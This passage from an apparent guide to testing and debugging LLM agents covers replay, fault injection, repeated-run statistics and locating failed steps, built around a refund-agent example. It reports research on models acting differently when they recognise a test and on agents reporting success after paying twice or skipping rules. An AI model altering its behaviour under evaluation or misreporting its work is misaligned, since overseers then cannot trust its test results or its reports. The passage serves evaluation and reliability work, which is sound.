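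The other agent helps engineers find the cause of failures in cloud services. One test requires it to consult the system's architecture before the logs, because several Amazon services produce similar error messages and an agent that starts with the logs can form the wrong hypothesis. Another mocks the tool results to imitate a deleted network rule, so the developers don't have to build an account with that fault. The remaining two examples test whether the agent can trace a failure through several services to its origin, and whether it still works after the architecture documents change.

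For the driver assistant, Kohl and colleagues report 96% *code coverage*, the share of the program that runs during the tests. The measured code has 136 statements, and the tests missed one. This figure doesn't measure coverage of the model's behavior. In the refund agent, run B makes one call fewer than run A and uses no additional lines of harness code. A suite could therefore execute every line without including a run where the agent skips the rules check. A more informative measure would count the situations tested, such as valid, expired and partial refunds, each with and without a tool failure.

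The evidence for the method's benefits is qualitative. Kohl and colleagues describe quicker diagnosis and tests that are easier to reuse, but they don't count faults found or hours saved. They acknowledge that measuring the benefits would take a large study comparing development with and without such tests. The pyramid also needs some adjustment for agents. In ordinary software, the many tests at the bottom exercise the same code that will run for customers. Tests that mock an agent's model leave out the part most likely to vary, so a team also needs many runs with the real model.

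### Replaying a recorded run

A stored trace can supply the answers, so the tester doesn't have to invent them. *Replay* means running an agent again from a stored trace and reusing some of the recorded results. Engineers use it to look for the causes of failures, and they can also use it to turn a past failure into a permanent test.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) distinguishes two forms of replay. In *full replay*, every model output and tool result comes from the record. In *cut-point replay*, the tester chooses some steps to run live with new code, and the rest come from the record. In one of the paper's six sample incidents, an agent bases the size of a refund on the order's identifier, for example refunding $1,001 on order 1001. The developers fix the tool by limiting the amount. Full replay can't test this fix because it returns the tool's old result without running the tool.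 Cut-point replay sends the model's faulty request from the record to the new tool, which should refuse it.

In all six incidents, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code, while full replay failed both. The models were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together. The result demonstrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how many faults it would find elsewhere.

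Replay breaks when a live part asks for something that the record doesn't contain. Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's instructions and replays run A with a live model and recorded tool results. The new version reads order 1001 and then asks for the customer's previous order as well. Run A includes no such call, so no stored answer exists. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) concludes that every replay needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. Three rules are reasonable:

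- Stop and report that the run has no verdict. The new call may be perfectly sensible, so this shouldn't count as a failure of the agent.
- Send the call to a sandbox that starts from the same state as the recorded run.
- Have a simulated tool answer it, and mark the answer as simulated in the new trace.

Returning the nearest stored answer would be a mistake, because the agent would receive the contents of order 1001 as if they belonged to the other order.

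A call that has a stored answer can still receive the wrong one. Chronicle matches by position, so the second call to a tool gets the second recorded result. It raises an error if the number of calls changes, but not if two calls swap places. An agent that reads two orders in the opposite sequence would get each order's contents under the other's number. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) instead matches by content, using a hash of the tool's name and arguments. This handles swapped calls but can fail in run D, where both refund requests have the same arguments. If the store keeps one answer per hash, the second request also times out, and the agent may keep retrying. Matching by content first, and then by position among identical calls, avoids both errors.

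Recorded model outputs are even more fragile. *The Log is the Agent* matches them to requests using a hash of the entire request, including the instructions and the list of tools, so changing one word of the instructions leaves every recorded output without a match. Recorded outputs are therefore suited to testing code changes. After a prompt change, the model has to run live, and the result may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. Because companies update the models they host, *NovaFabric* (2026) treats running the same prompt a month later as "a new experiment".

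### Injecting faults

Chronicle can't yet reproduce an error recorded at a replayed step, so it couldn't replay the timeout in run D. The shop can create the timeout itself. Deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds is called *fault injection*. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the use of fault injection on live internet services to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's own systems.

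To reproduce run D, the shop's test version of the payment service records the refund and then withholds the reply:

```python
def refund(order, amount, key=None):
    if key in completed:              # a repeated request
        return completed[key]
    row = refunds_table.add(order, amount)
    if key is not None:
        completed[key] = row
    if fault_is_due():                # true for the first request only
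        raise Timeout()
    return row
```

Without an idempotency key, this produces the two payments of run D. If both attempts use the same key, the table contains a single $30 row.

The harness should create the key from details that identify the refund, such as the customer's request, the order and the item. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) suggests hashing the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. Including the block of time is risky for refunds because a retry just after the block ends would get a new key and pay again, while two genuine refunds of the same amount within one block could count as one.

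Once a repeated call is harmless, the shop should replace its limit of one refund call with a limit of one payment.

A single fault test isn't enough, because an agent could pass it by never retrying. *RetryBench* (2026) warns that counting only duplicates rewards this kind of inaction, and that counting only good outcomes rewards a reckless retry that happened to work. The test suite needs several faults that look identical to the agent:

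| What happened to the first $30 request | Paid if the agent gives up | Paid if it retries without a key | Paid if it retries with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached the service | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| The service paid and the reply was lost | $30 | $60 | $30 |
| It was delayed and the service paid later | $30 | $60 | $30 |

In all three cases the agent receives only a timeout. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on such faults in a sandbox of six services, over 25,930 runs. When the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether the first attempt had worked. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Across all the models, agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action, so the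 closing message is unreliable here too.

Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within a time $T$ when its first request is lost. It must then send a second request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed by more than $T$ plus the time a payment takes to appear in the records, the agent receives the same information up to the retry as it would if the request had been lost. It therefore sends the second request, and both go through. Waiting before the check works only if the shop knows the longest possible delay.

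This limits the other repair for run D, a tool that looks up past payments. In Li's tests with lost replies, agents that checked before retrying caused duplicates in 0.8% of runs when the records were up to date and in 13.4% when they lagged. Letting every action accept a key worked better, reducing overall duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it on the second, which is a good reason to have the harness attach the key.

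A shop can prevent a second payment and still not know whether the first one happened. Xu (2026) studied this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by using recorded model outputs with live execution code and crashing the program at chosen moments. With all safeguards on, none of 200 interrupted and repeated actions took effect twice, compared with 117 of 200 under simpler designs. When Xu switched off the step that consults the outside service after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 actions that had taken effect before the crash remained unresolved in the program's own record. A refund test should therefore also check that the shop's records end up showing the payment as completed.

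Fault tests are easier to compare when each version of the agent is tested with the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore generates its faults from fixed random seeds. These faults include plausible but wrong results that raise no error, such as a rules check that returns the wrong amount. The trace should also record the injected fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks it on the affected span so that an engineer doesn't later mistake it for a real outage.

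### AgentNoiseBench

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such disturbances affected 24 models. They drew their categories from logs of real use. These include vague, contradictory and irrelevant instructions from users, and failed calls, incomplete results and false information from tools. They added the disturbances to existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and ran each task four times. They counted a run as a success only if the outcome was right and the disturbance hadn't led the agent into an invalid step.

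Scores fell by 20.8% on average relative to undisturbed runs. Faulty tools lowered scores more than difficult users did. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.81 on τ²-bench without disturbances, 0.72 with a difficult user and 0.61 with faulty tools. Failed tool calls were the most harmful, with an average score of 0.31. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a confused customer means but cannot guess the contents of a record it never received.

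The average fall comes from deliberately hard cases, so it isn't a forecast for ordinary use. The researchers tuned the instructions for generating disturbances to lower a strong reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Their claim that reasoning doesn't bring robustness is less well supported. They report that reasoning models were less robust in most settings, and suggest that these models construct elaborate explanations for meaningless noise. But their τ²-bench scores cover eight models or model families with reasoning both on and off, and in six of the eight, faulty tools caused a smaller relative drop in score with reasoning on. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. A team choosing between the two modes should test both with its own set of tool faults.

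### When a test looks like a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In *HarvestBench* (2026), an agent in a farming game can accept a loss to avoid running over animals. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 that the task was an evaluation, without saying what it measured, reduced how often it ran them over from 19% to 10%. The same notice had no significant effect on Claude Haiku 4.5.

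Models sometimes mention in their reasoning, unprompted, that they may be in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, because the more obviously dangerous tasks may also look more like tests. In one run, a model poured a hazardous liquid after reasoning that this was probably the expected action in the evaluation.

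Experiments that directly change the model's awareness are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Anthropic reports, in a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some misbehavior, particularly cooperation with harmful requests, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little causal effect on open reasoning models and another in which awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Test awareness clearly affects some models on some tasks, but no general correction would turn a test score into a rate for real use.

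A model can recognize a test without saying so, so searching the trace for remarks about being tested won't settle whether it noticed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

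Making the test environment more realistic helps up to a point. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an improved environment that models could no longer reliably distinguish from real use when the tasks were ordinary. They could still recognize alignment tests from the tasks themselves. A refund request is an ordinary task, so it is less likely to reveal that the shop is running a test. The shop should avoid customers called "Test User" and tools with "mock" in their names, and take the wording of its test requests from real ones, with personal details removed. It can also run the same cases with and without an obvious sign of testing. If the agent skips the rules check more often without the sign, the other test results are probably too favorable.

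### How many runs are enough?

An agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks in twelve configurations, 60,000 runs in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove these differences. Two runs at temperature 0 produced identical output for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then searched different places, and only one fixed the bug.

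Two measures summarize repeated runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all of them do. If each run has a 90% chance of success, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Pass@k makes sense when someone can discard the failures, as when a programmer picks the one working patch out of four. It is the wrong measure for refunds, because a failed attempt may already have paid the wrong amount.

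The true $p$ is unknown, so the tester estimates pass^k from $n$ runs of a task, of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The formula gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and $k=4$, 126 of the 210 possible groups contain no failure, so the estimate is 60%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that raising the observed success rate to the $k$th power gives estimates that are too high on average, because lucky samples raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it. For an agent with a true success rate of 90% and $k=4$, estimates made this way from ten runs would average about 70%, although the correct figure is 66%.

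The tester should also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them five times out of five. It actually did so for 15.5%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

A clean record can hide a substantial failure rate. If an agent fails in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 60 runs is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. In general, after $n$ runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

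$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 4.9% for 60 runs. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 runs without a single failure.

Comparing two versions takes even more. Suppose the current agent succeeds in 95% of runs and the tester wants to notice if a new one succeeds in only 90%. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and a 20% risk of missing a real one. The number of runs for each version is then

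$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With 0.95 and 0.90, this comes to 435 independent runs per version.

The word "independent" matters, because 435 runs of one refund request say a lot about that request and little about others. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average success rate into two parts:

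$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN}$$

Here $\rho$ is a task's success probability and $\tau^2$ is its variance between tasks. More runs per task reduce only the second part. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error almost three times too small. The shop would learn more from 435 different requests than from 20 requests repeated 22 times.

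Something outside the agent can also link runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) mentions a shared prompt template and cache state as examples. If a sandbox starts with a faulty copy of the refunds table, a hundred runs may all fail for that one reason. Resetting the sandbox before every run removes some of these links, and spreading the runs over several days can reveal others.

Testing both versions on the same requests usually reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes on each task under two settings, using a statistical test for paired data. The test can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, even if the agent still isn't fully reliable.

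### A rule for blocking a release

The shop should write its rule before it sees any results, since a team that wants to release can always find a reason to excuse a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results in advance and reporting each measure separately, so that a high score on one can't hide a low score on another. It also suggests more runs where mistakes are more serious. For the refund agent, the rule could be:

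1. Run the tests with a mocked model and the replays after every change to the code. Any failure blocks the release, because these tests should give the same result each time.
2. Before a release, run the new and current versions in the sandbox on the same 435 varied requests, including expired orders and the three kinds of timeout.
3. Block the release if the new version even once refunds without permission, pays twice or reads an order before verifying the customer.
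4. Block it if the new version's success rate is more than 3.5 percentage points below the current one's. With 435 runs each, this catches a real fall from 95% to 90% about four times in five.
5. Repeat a run only if the sandbox broke down or the trace is incomplete, and report how often this happened.

Teams commonly make the mistake of rerunning every failed case up to twice and accepting any pass, which means they are measuring pass@3 without realizing it. An agent that fails 10% of the time will then pass 99.9% of its cases.

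The third point is strict. An agent that breaks one of those requirements in one run out of 1,000 has a 35% chance of being blocked, but the team then has a trace of a real violation to investigate. The greater danger is that an agent with one violation in 200 runs still has an 11% chance of a clean result, which is one more reason to have the refund tool enforce the rules itself.

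## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

When a test blocks a release, the developers have a failed run, its trace and the name of the check that failed. In run D, the final-state check found two refunds where there should be one. The developers can't repair anything yet, because the extra row could come from a bad decision by the model, a harness that sent one request twice or a payment service that lost a reply. Diagnosis narrows this down in four steps:

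1. Confirm the failure in the state.
2. Walk back from the wrong state to the first action that made the failure unavoidable.
3. Decide whether the model, the harness, a tool or the specification was at fault.
4. Test that explanation by changing one thing and rerunning the agent.

The first step is to check the test itself for faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent, because outdated test data or a missing permission can make a correct action look wrong. For example, the snapshot from before the run would show a refund left over from an earlier test. In less obvious cases, the tester can run the same agent in a fresh environment and see whether it fails again.

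### The first error and the decisive step

To walk back, the tester starts from the wrong data and finds what wrote it. In run D, the shared identifiers link the second $30 row to `call_5`, which the model emitted in span 10, where the prompt ended with a timeout error. The lost reply in span 09 was the first thing to go wrong. The decisive step was the second refund request in span 10, because until then the customer had received exactly $30. The failure was visible only in the refunds table, because both later tool calls succeeded.

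*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the error occurred three steps before the wrong answer. A team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two rankings at step 16, and the team answered "five" at step 19. The correct answer was six. The ranking retrieved at step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent left it out of the comparison. A tester who read only step 19 would see that the team had counted its list correctly, but not that the list was missing a film.

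Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by an imagined correction. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with a correct action at step $t$ and the later actions adjusted to remain correct. The error at step $t$ is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)})=0$$

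If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Read literally, this definition applies too broadly, because even a harmless early mistake can count as decisive if someone also corrects every later step.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a stricter test. For each change that the agent made to the database, a program checks whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. The decisive step is the earliest change after which they can't. In run D, the required state is still reachable after the first refund but not after the second, because the agent has no tool for taking money back.

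Run C has no decisive step in this sense, because the agent stopped and could still have paid. Such omissions are common. Among 596 failed τ-bench runs by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, Naagarajan and Streif could verify a decisive step in only 66. The share varies widely with the agent and the task. For GPT-4.1 on the newer τ²-bench, it was 63.3% in retail tasks and 87.4% in telecom tasks. For an omission, the tester has to pick the point where the agent should have acted, and that choice is partly a matter of convention.

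Run B ends in the right state, so the test finds nothing there either. But the same idea works for the shop's rule that the agent must call `check_refund_rules` before sending a refund. Once the agent has sent the refund without that call, it can no longer satisfy the rule, so the refund is the decisive step.

The first error in a trace may not be the one that made the run fail, because agents correct many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop programs. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors in the dataset, or 52%. Half of the recoveries that could be timed took at most two steps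 in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, but the longest took 78.

Recovery also varied with the model. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

Unrecovered errors and task failure often don't occur together. When the agents recovered from none of their errors, they still completed the task in 20.6% of runs, so some errors did no harm. When they recovered from all of them, they still failed in 40% of runs, so something else must have gone wrong. These figures depend on the error labels, which two language models proposed and three researchers checked. The researchers could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced their judgment.

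### Model, harness, tool or specification?

Once the tester has found the decisive step, the contents of the spans around it usually narrow down the fault:

| Possible fault | What the tester finds | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The prompt contained the rule, the facts and the right tool, but the output was wrong | The agent skips the rules check in run B |
| Harness | The tool received something other than what the model emitted, or the prompt lacks a result that the tool returned | A refund of $30 becomes $3,000 |
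| Tool | The reply was false, incomplete or missing | The payment service loses its reply in run D |
| Specification | The instructions conflict or do not cover the case | No instruction explains what to do when a refund times out |

LangChain's *AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a support agent that gives a customer seven days to return an item when the current policy allows 30. The trace shows that the mistake, which looks like a model error, came from retrieving a retired version of the policy, so a better model would probably have given the same wrong answer.

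Several parts can share the fault. In run D, the service lost the reply, the instructions did not cover timeouts, the model retried and the harness attached no idempotency key. When the evidence cannot distinguish between the plausible causes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the verdict "unresolved". A confident guess may lead developers to fix the wrong part.

Published lists of failures can suggest causes that a tester might not think of. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed runs in which agents worked with airline bookings, shop orders, files, medical records and customer data. They divided each task into subtasks and placed the failure at the first one that went wrong, ignoring slips that the agent corrected without harm. They found six types of failure between agents and their environments. The examples in this table apply them to the refund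 agent:

| Type of failure | Example | Possible change to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not find all the data it needs | It reads only the first page of a long order | Report how many items remain |
| It loses track of where it is | It reads order 1002 and believes it is still in order 1001 | Repeat the order number in every reply |
| It processes a tool's output incorrectly | It adds up three prices wrongly | Return the total as well |
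| It breaks a rule of the business, or wrongly refuses a valid request | It refunds an expired order | Have the tool reject the refund |
| It does not follow the user's instructions | It refunds the mug when the customer asked for a replacement | None |
| It runs out of steps or tokens | It reaches its limit before paying | Combine calls that usually occur together |

The types of failure varied greatly by task. With medical records, missing data caused at least 90% of the failures for each of the three models tested. The tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agents often didn't realize that more existed.

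Song and colleagues also used a test that any team can copy. When an agent made an arithmetic mistake, they gave the model the same numbers without the rest of the conversation, and it consistently got the answer right. They concluded that the model could do the calculation but that other material in the prompt had distracted it. In that case, shortening the prompt or moving the calculation into a tool is a better fix than switching models.

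Fixing one fault can expose another. After Song and colleagues changed the medical tools, failures from missing data fell from ten to zero across 30 tasks with GPT-4.1, but four runs now failed because the agent ran out of steps or tokens. Before the change, the agent had stopped too early to reach those limits.

Systems with several agents can fail in further ways. MAST, a widely used list from 2025, contains 14 types of failure drawn from more than 1,600 traces, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). These failures concern system design, coordination between agents and the verification of results. Suppose the shop had one agent check the rules and another issue refunds. If the first agent found that only $20 was refundable but did not pass this on, the second might refund $30. Each agent's trace could look reasonable, and the tester would find the fault only by comparing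 what the first agent found with what the second received.

### Changing one result and rerunning

The tester now has an explanation for run D: the agent paid twice because it had no confirmation of the first payment. The model's stated reasoning may agree with this, but that is only a claim to check. A stronger test changes the reply and leaves everything else as it was:

1. Restore the sandbox to its condition just after the first payment, with one $30 row in the refunds table.
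2. Rebuild the prompt from span 10, which ends with the timeout error, and let the real model continue from there. Do this 20 times, restoring the sandbox each time.
3. Repeat the 20 runs with the timeout error replaced by the reply "refund recorded."
4. In each group, count the runs that end with more than one refund.

Suppose the agent pays twice in 14 of the 20 runs after a timeout and in none of the 20 after "refund recorded." If the reply made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a million. The shop can conclude that the reply affects whether the agent pays again in this situation.

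The unchanged reruns are needed because a model can act differently each time it receives the same prompt. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for testing diagnoses, calls them a placebo. It runs the agent five times from a replacement action and five times from the original, then subtracts the original's success rate from the replacement's. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise measures how much the outcome varies when the model decides again at the same step.

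*CausalFlow* (2026) scores a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. That rule alone could easily mislead the shop. In the example, 30% of the unchanged reruns ended with a single refund. If the tester made five reruns with a meaningless change, such as an extra space in the prompt, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

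The two groups must also start from the same conditions. *ReplayRCA* repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result is identical before it changes anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that a running program also has hidden state, such as its random number generator and open connections. It recommends starting both groups from one restored copy and comparing that copy with the live run.

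Six of the 20 runs after a timeout did not pay twice, so a timeout makes the duplicate likely but not certain. With so few runs, the true rate of duplicates after a timeout could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, and the rate after "refund recorded" could be as high as 14%. Both estimates apply only to this prompt, model and harness. The shop would need to test other orders to learn how often timeouts cause duplicates in general.

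The reply "refund recorded" also changed two things at once, removing an error and adding a confirmation. The tester could add a third group with the reply "refund failed, no money moved", which makes a second attempt correct. If the agent retries equally often after that reply and after a timeout, it is probably treating an unknown result as a failure.

The result also doesn't determine which part to repair. A clearer reply would help, but a service that has lost its connection cannot send one. The tester can compare other repairs, such as an idempotency key or an instruction not to repeat refunds, by rerunning from the same point with each one.

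### How well do models locate errors?

Reading traces by hand is slow. For a benchmark called Who&When, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on research questions. Each label names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The labeling took the experts about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same steps. They tried giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps. The predictions were more useful when combined across runs. All three methods correctly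 identified which agent in one system made the most decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, because a trace can contain many errors and the model has to find and classify them all. The benchmark has 148 OpenTelemetry traces from agents that searched the web or repaired software, and experts marked 841 errors in them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the search traces and 5.0% on the software traces when both the location and the type of error had to be right. Three of the eight models could not fit the software traces into their prompts.

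Results improved in 2026, when DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When failures. The same underlying model found only 17.9% when given the whole log at once. DeFA has a model link each step to the earlier results it used, then follows those links from suspicious steps to their sources and effects. It reached 80.3% on 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, but the whole-log method scored 69.7% there, so these cases are much easier. Researchers deliberately inserted the errors in Who&When Pro, which may make them easier to spot than natural ones.

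The two papers with the highest scores on TRAIL measure different things. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, report the share of marked errors that their system found: 44% for the search traces and 10% for the software traces. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report the share of the errors their system reported that matched a marked error. Their figures are 61.6% and 63.8%, for a product of their company, Deepchecks. If a system reported only one error in a trace with six, and that report was correct, it would score 17% by the first measure and 100% by the second. A team that wants to find every error needs the first measure, which is still low for software traces.

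Both papers suggest that how a model reads the trace matters a great deal. Sanayei and colleagues have the model retrieve small parts of the trace and check each claim against its source. When they gave the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the whole trace in one pass, it found 22% of the errors in the search traces and 4% of those in the software traces.

A method can also score high because of where the labels fall in the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step without reading the run. In three groups of τ-bench failures, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and no method they tested did better. Most of these failures were omissions, which the researchers had by convention labeled at the point where the agent gave up. When they counted only failures with a verified decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

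Always naming the first, middle or last step is right at most 16% of the time on Who&When, so such a rule cannot explain DeFA's result there. *RecordRoute* (2026) is less convincing. It found the exact step in 82% of cases from task benchmarks absent from its training, but in only 49.0% of cases from unfamiliar agent frameworks, where always naming the last step scored 49.4%. A team with its own harness should therefore test such a tool on a few failures it has already diagnosed.

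A model's suggestion can save time even when it misses the exact step where the run went wrong. DeFA came within three steps of the correct one in 71.7% of the Who&When failures, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps in 72.8% of its cases. In a 100-step trace, that gives a person a short stretch to read first. The suggestion is a good starting point for the rerun experiment, but too unreliable to replace it.

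### Turning a failure into a permanent test

After diagnosing a failure from real use, the team can keep it as a test, so that a later change does not quietly bring the fault back. Suppose run D happened to a real customer. The work goes as follows:

1. *Reduce the trace.* Remove one message or tool result at a time, rerun the agent several times, and leave the item out if the failure remains about as frequent. An earlier question about delivery times can probably go, but the timeout has to stay. LangChain recommends testing a single step when the problem lies there, and the whole conversation when the right answer depends on earlier messages.
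2. *Remove personal data.* Replace the customer's details with invented ones, the same in the messages and the database, and check that the agent still fails. If an apostrophe in the customer's surname had broken a search, a plainer name would hide the fault.
3. *Fix the starting state.* Store the order, the refunds table, the instructions and the versions of the model and harness. Set the date as well, or the order will eventually pass its refund deadline and the test will fail for a new reason. Reuse the test payment service that withholds its first reply.
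4. *Write the check.* Require exactly one new row in the refunds table, for $30 against order 1001. Counting payments instead of refund calls lets a safe retry pass.
5. *Run the test before and after the repair.* It should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. If it passes on the old version, it does not reproduce the fault.

A single pass after the repair is weak evidence that it worked, because the old agent pays twice in only about 70% of runs and passes the other 30%. If the repair had no effect, three passes in a row would happen in only $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of attempts.

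If the fix is an idempotency key in the harness, testing it with a mocked model that always requests the second refund removes this uncertainty. Testing a new instruction to the model still requires repeated live runs.

A repair can also fit the known case too closely. Song and colleagues' changes to the tools raised success rates by 11.8% on average in the tasks they studied, but by 7.0% in tasks they had set aside. LangChain suggests adding similar cases alongside the original failure. For run D, these could include a timeout on a larger refund, two timeouts in a row, and an order with two broken items that each deserve a refund. The shop should hold some of these cases back until the developers finish the repair.

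## What trace checks catch and how often they are wrong

A permanent test starts from a failure that somebody noticed, and a corrupt success like run B would probably have gone unnoticed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes corrupt successes from *false successes*, failed runs that the agent reports as successes, such as run C. A final-state check already catches run C, so the value of checking the path depends largely on how common runs like B are and how reliably path checks find them.

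### Four comparisons and a gate

Three researchers at Amadeus, a travel technology company, developed a method for finding corrupt successes, which they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a judge model reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls and their results, and makes four comparisons:

- *Actions against policy.* Run B fails here, because the agent skipped the rules check.
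- *Statements against policy.* An agent fails if it tells a customer that the shop never refunds mugs.
- *Statements against data.* An agent fails if it gives the mug's price as $35 when the order lists $30.
- *Claims against actions.* Run C fails here, because the agent promised a refund and never issued one.

The judge also checks whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered direct questions. Each of the six checks gives a 1 or a 0, and the method multiplies them by the benchmark's own score $U$:

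$$U' = U \cdot I_{\text{actions}} \cdot I_{\text{policy}} \cdot I_{\text{data}} \cdot I_{\text{claims}} \cdot I_{\text{wishes}} \cdot I_{\text{questions}}$$

A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so the formula works as a gate.

In one run, a customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade a flight from basic economy. The agent quoted an extra $69 without looking up the new fare, and the customer agreed to pay it from a gift card. The airline's system then charged $209. τ-bench gave the run full marks because the final database was correct. The researchers found three faults: the quoted price had no source, the customer had agreed to a much smaller charge, and the policy required the agent to confirm the actual amount first. The gated score is

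$$U' = 1 \cdot 0 \cdot 1 \cdot 0 \cdot 1 \cdot 0 \cdot 1 = 0$$

The researchers also say the agent made up the original price of $131, because the customer had paid $161. That looks doubtful, though the run should fail either way. The new fare was $340, and subtracting the $209 charge leaves $131, so the airline's system seems to have used the same figure.

Three models attempted τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 was the judge and had the policy and the correct outcome for each task. The table also gives pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed.

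| Model and tasks | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
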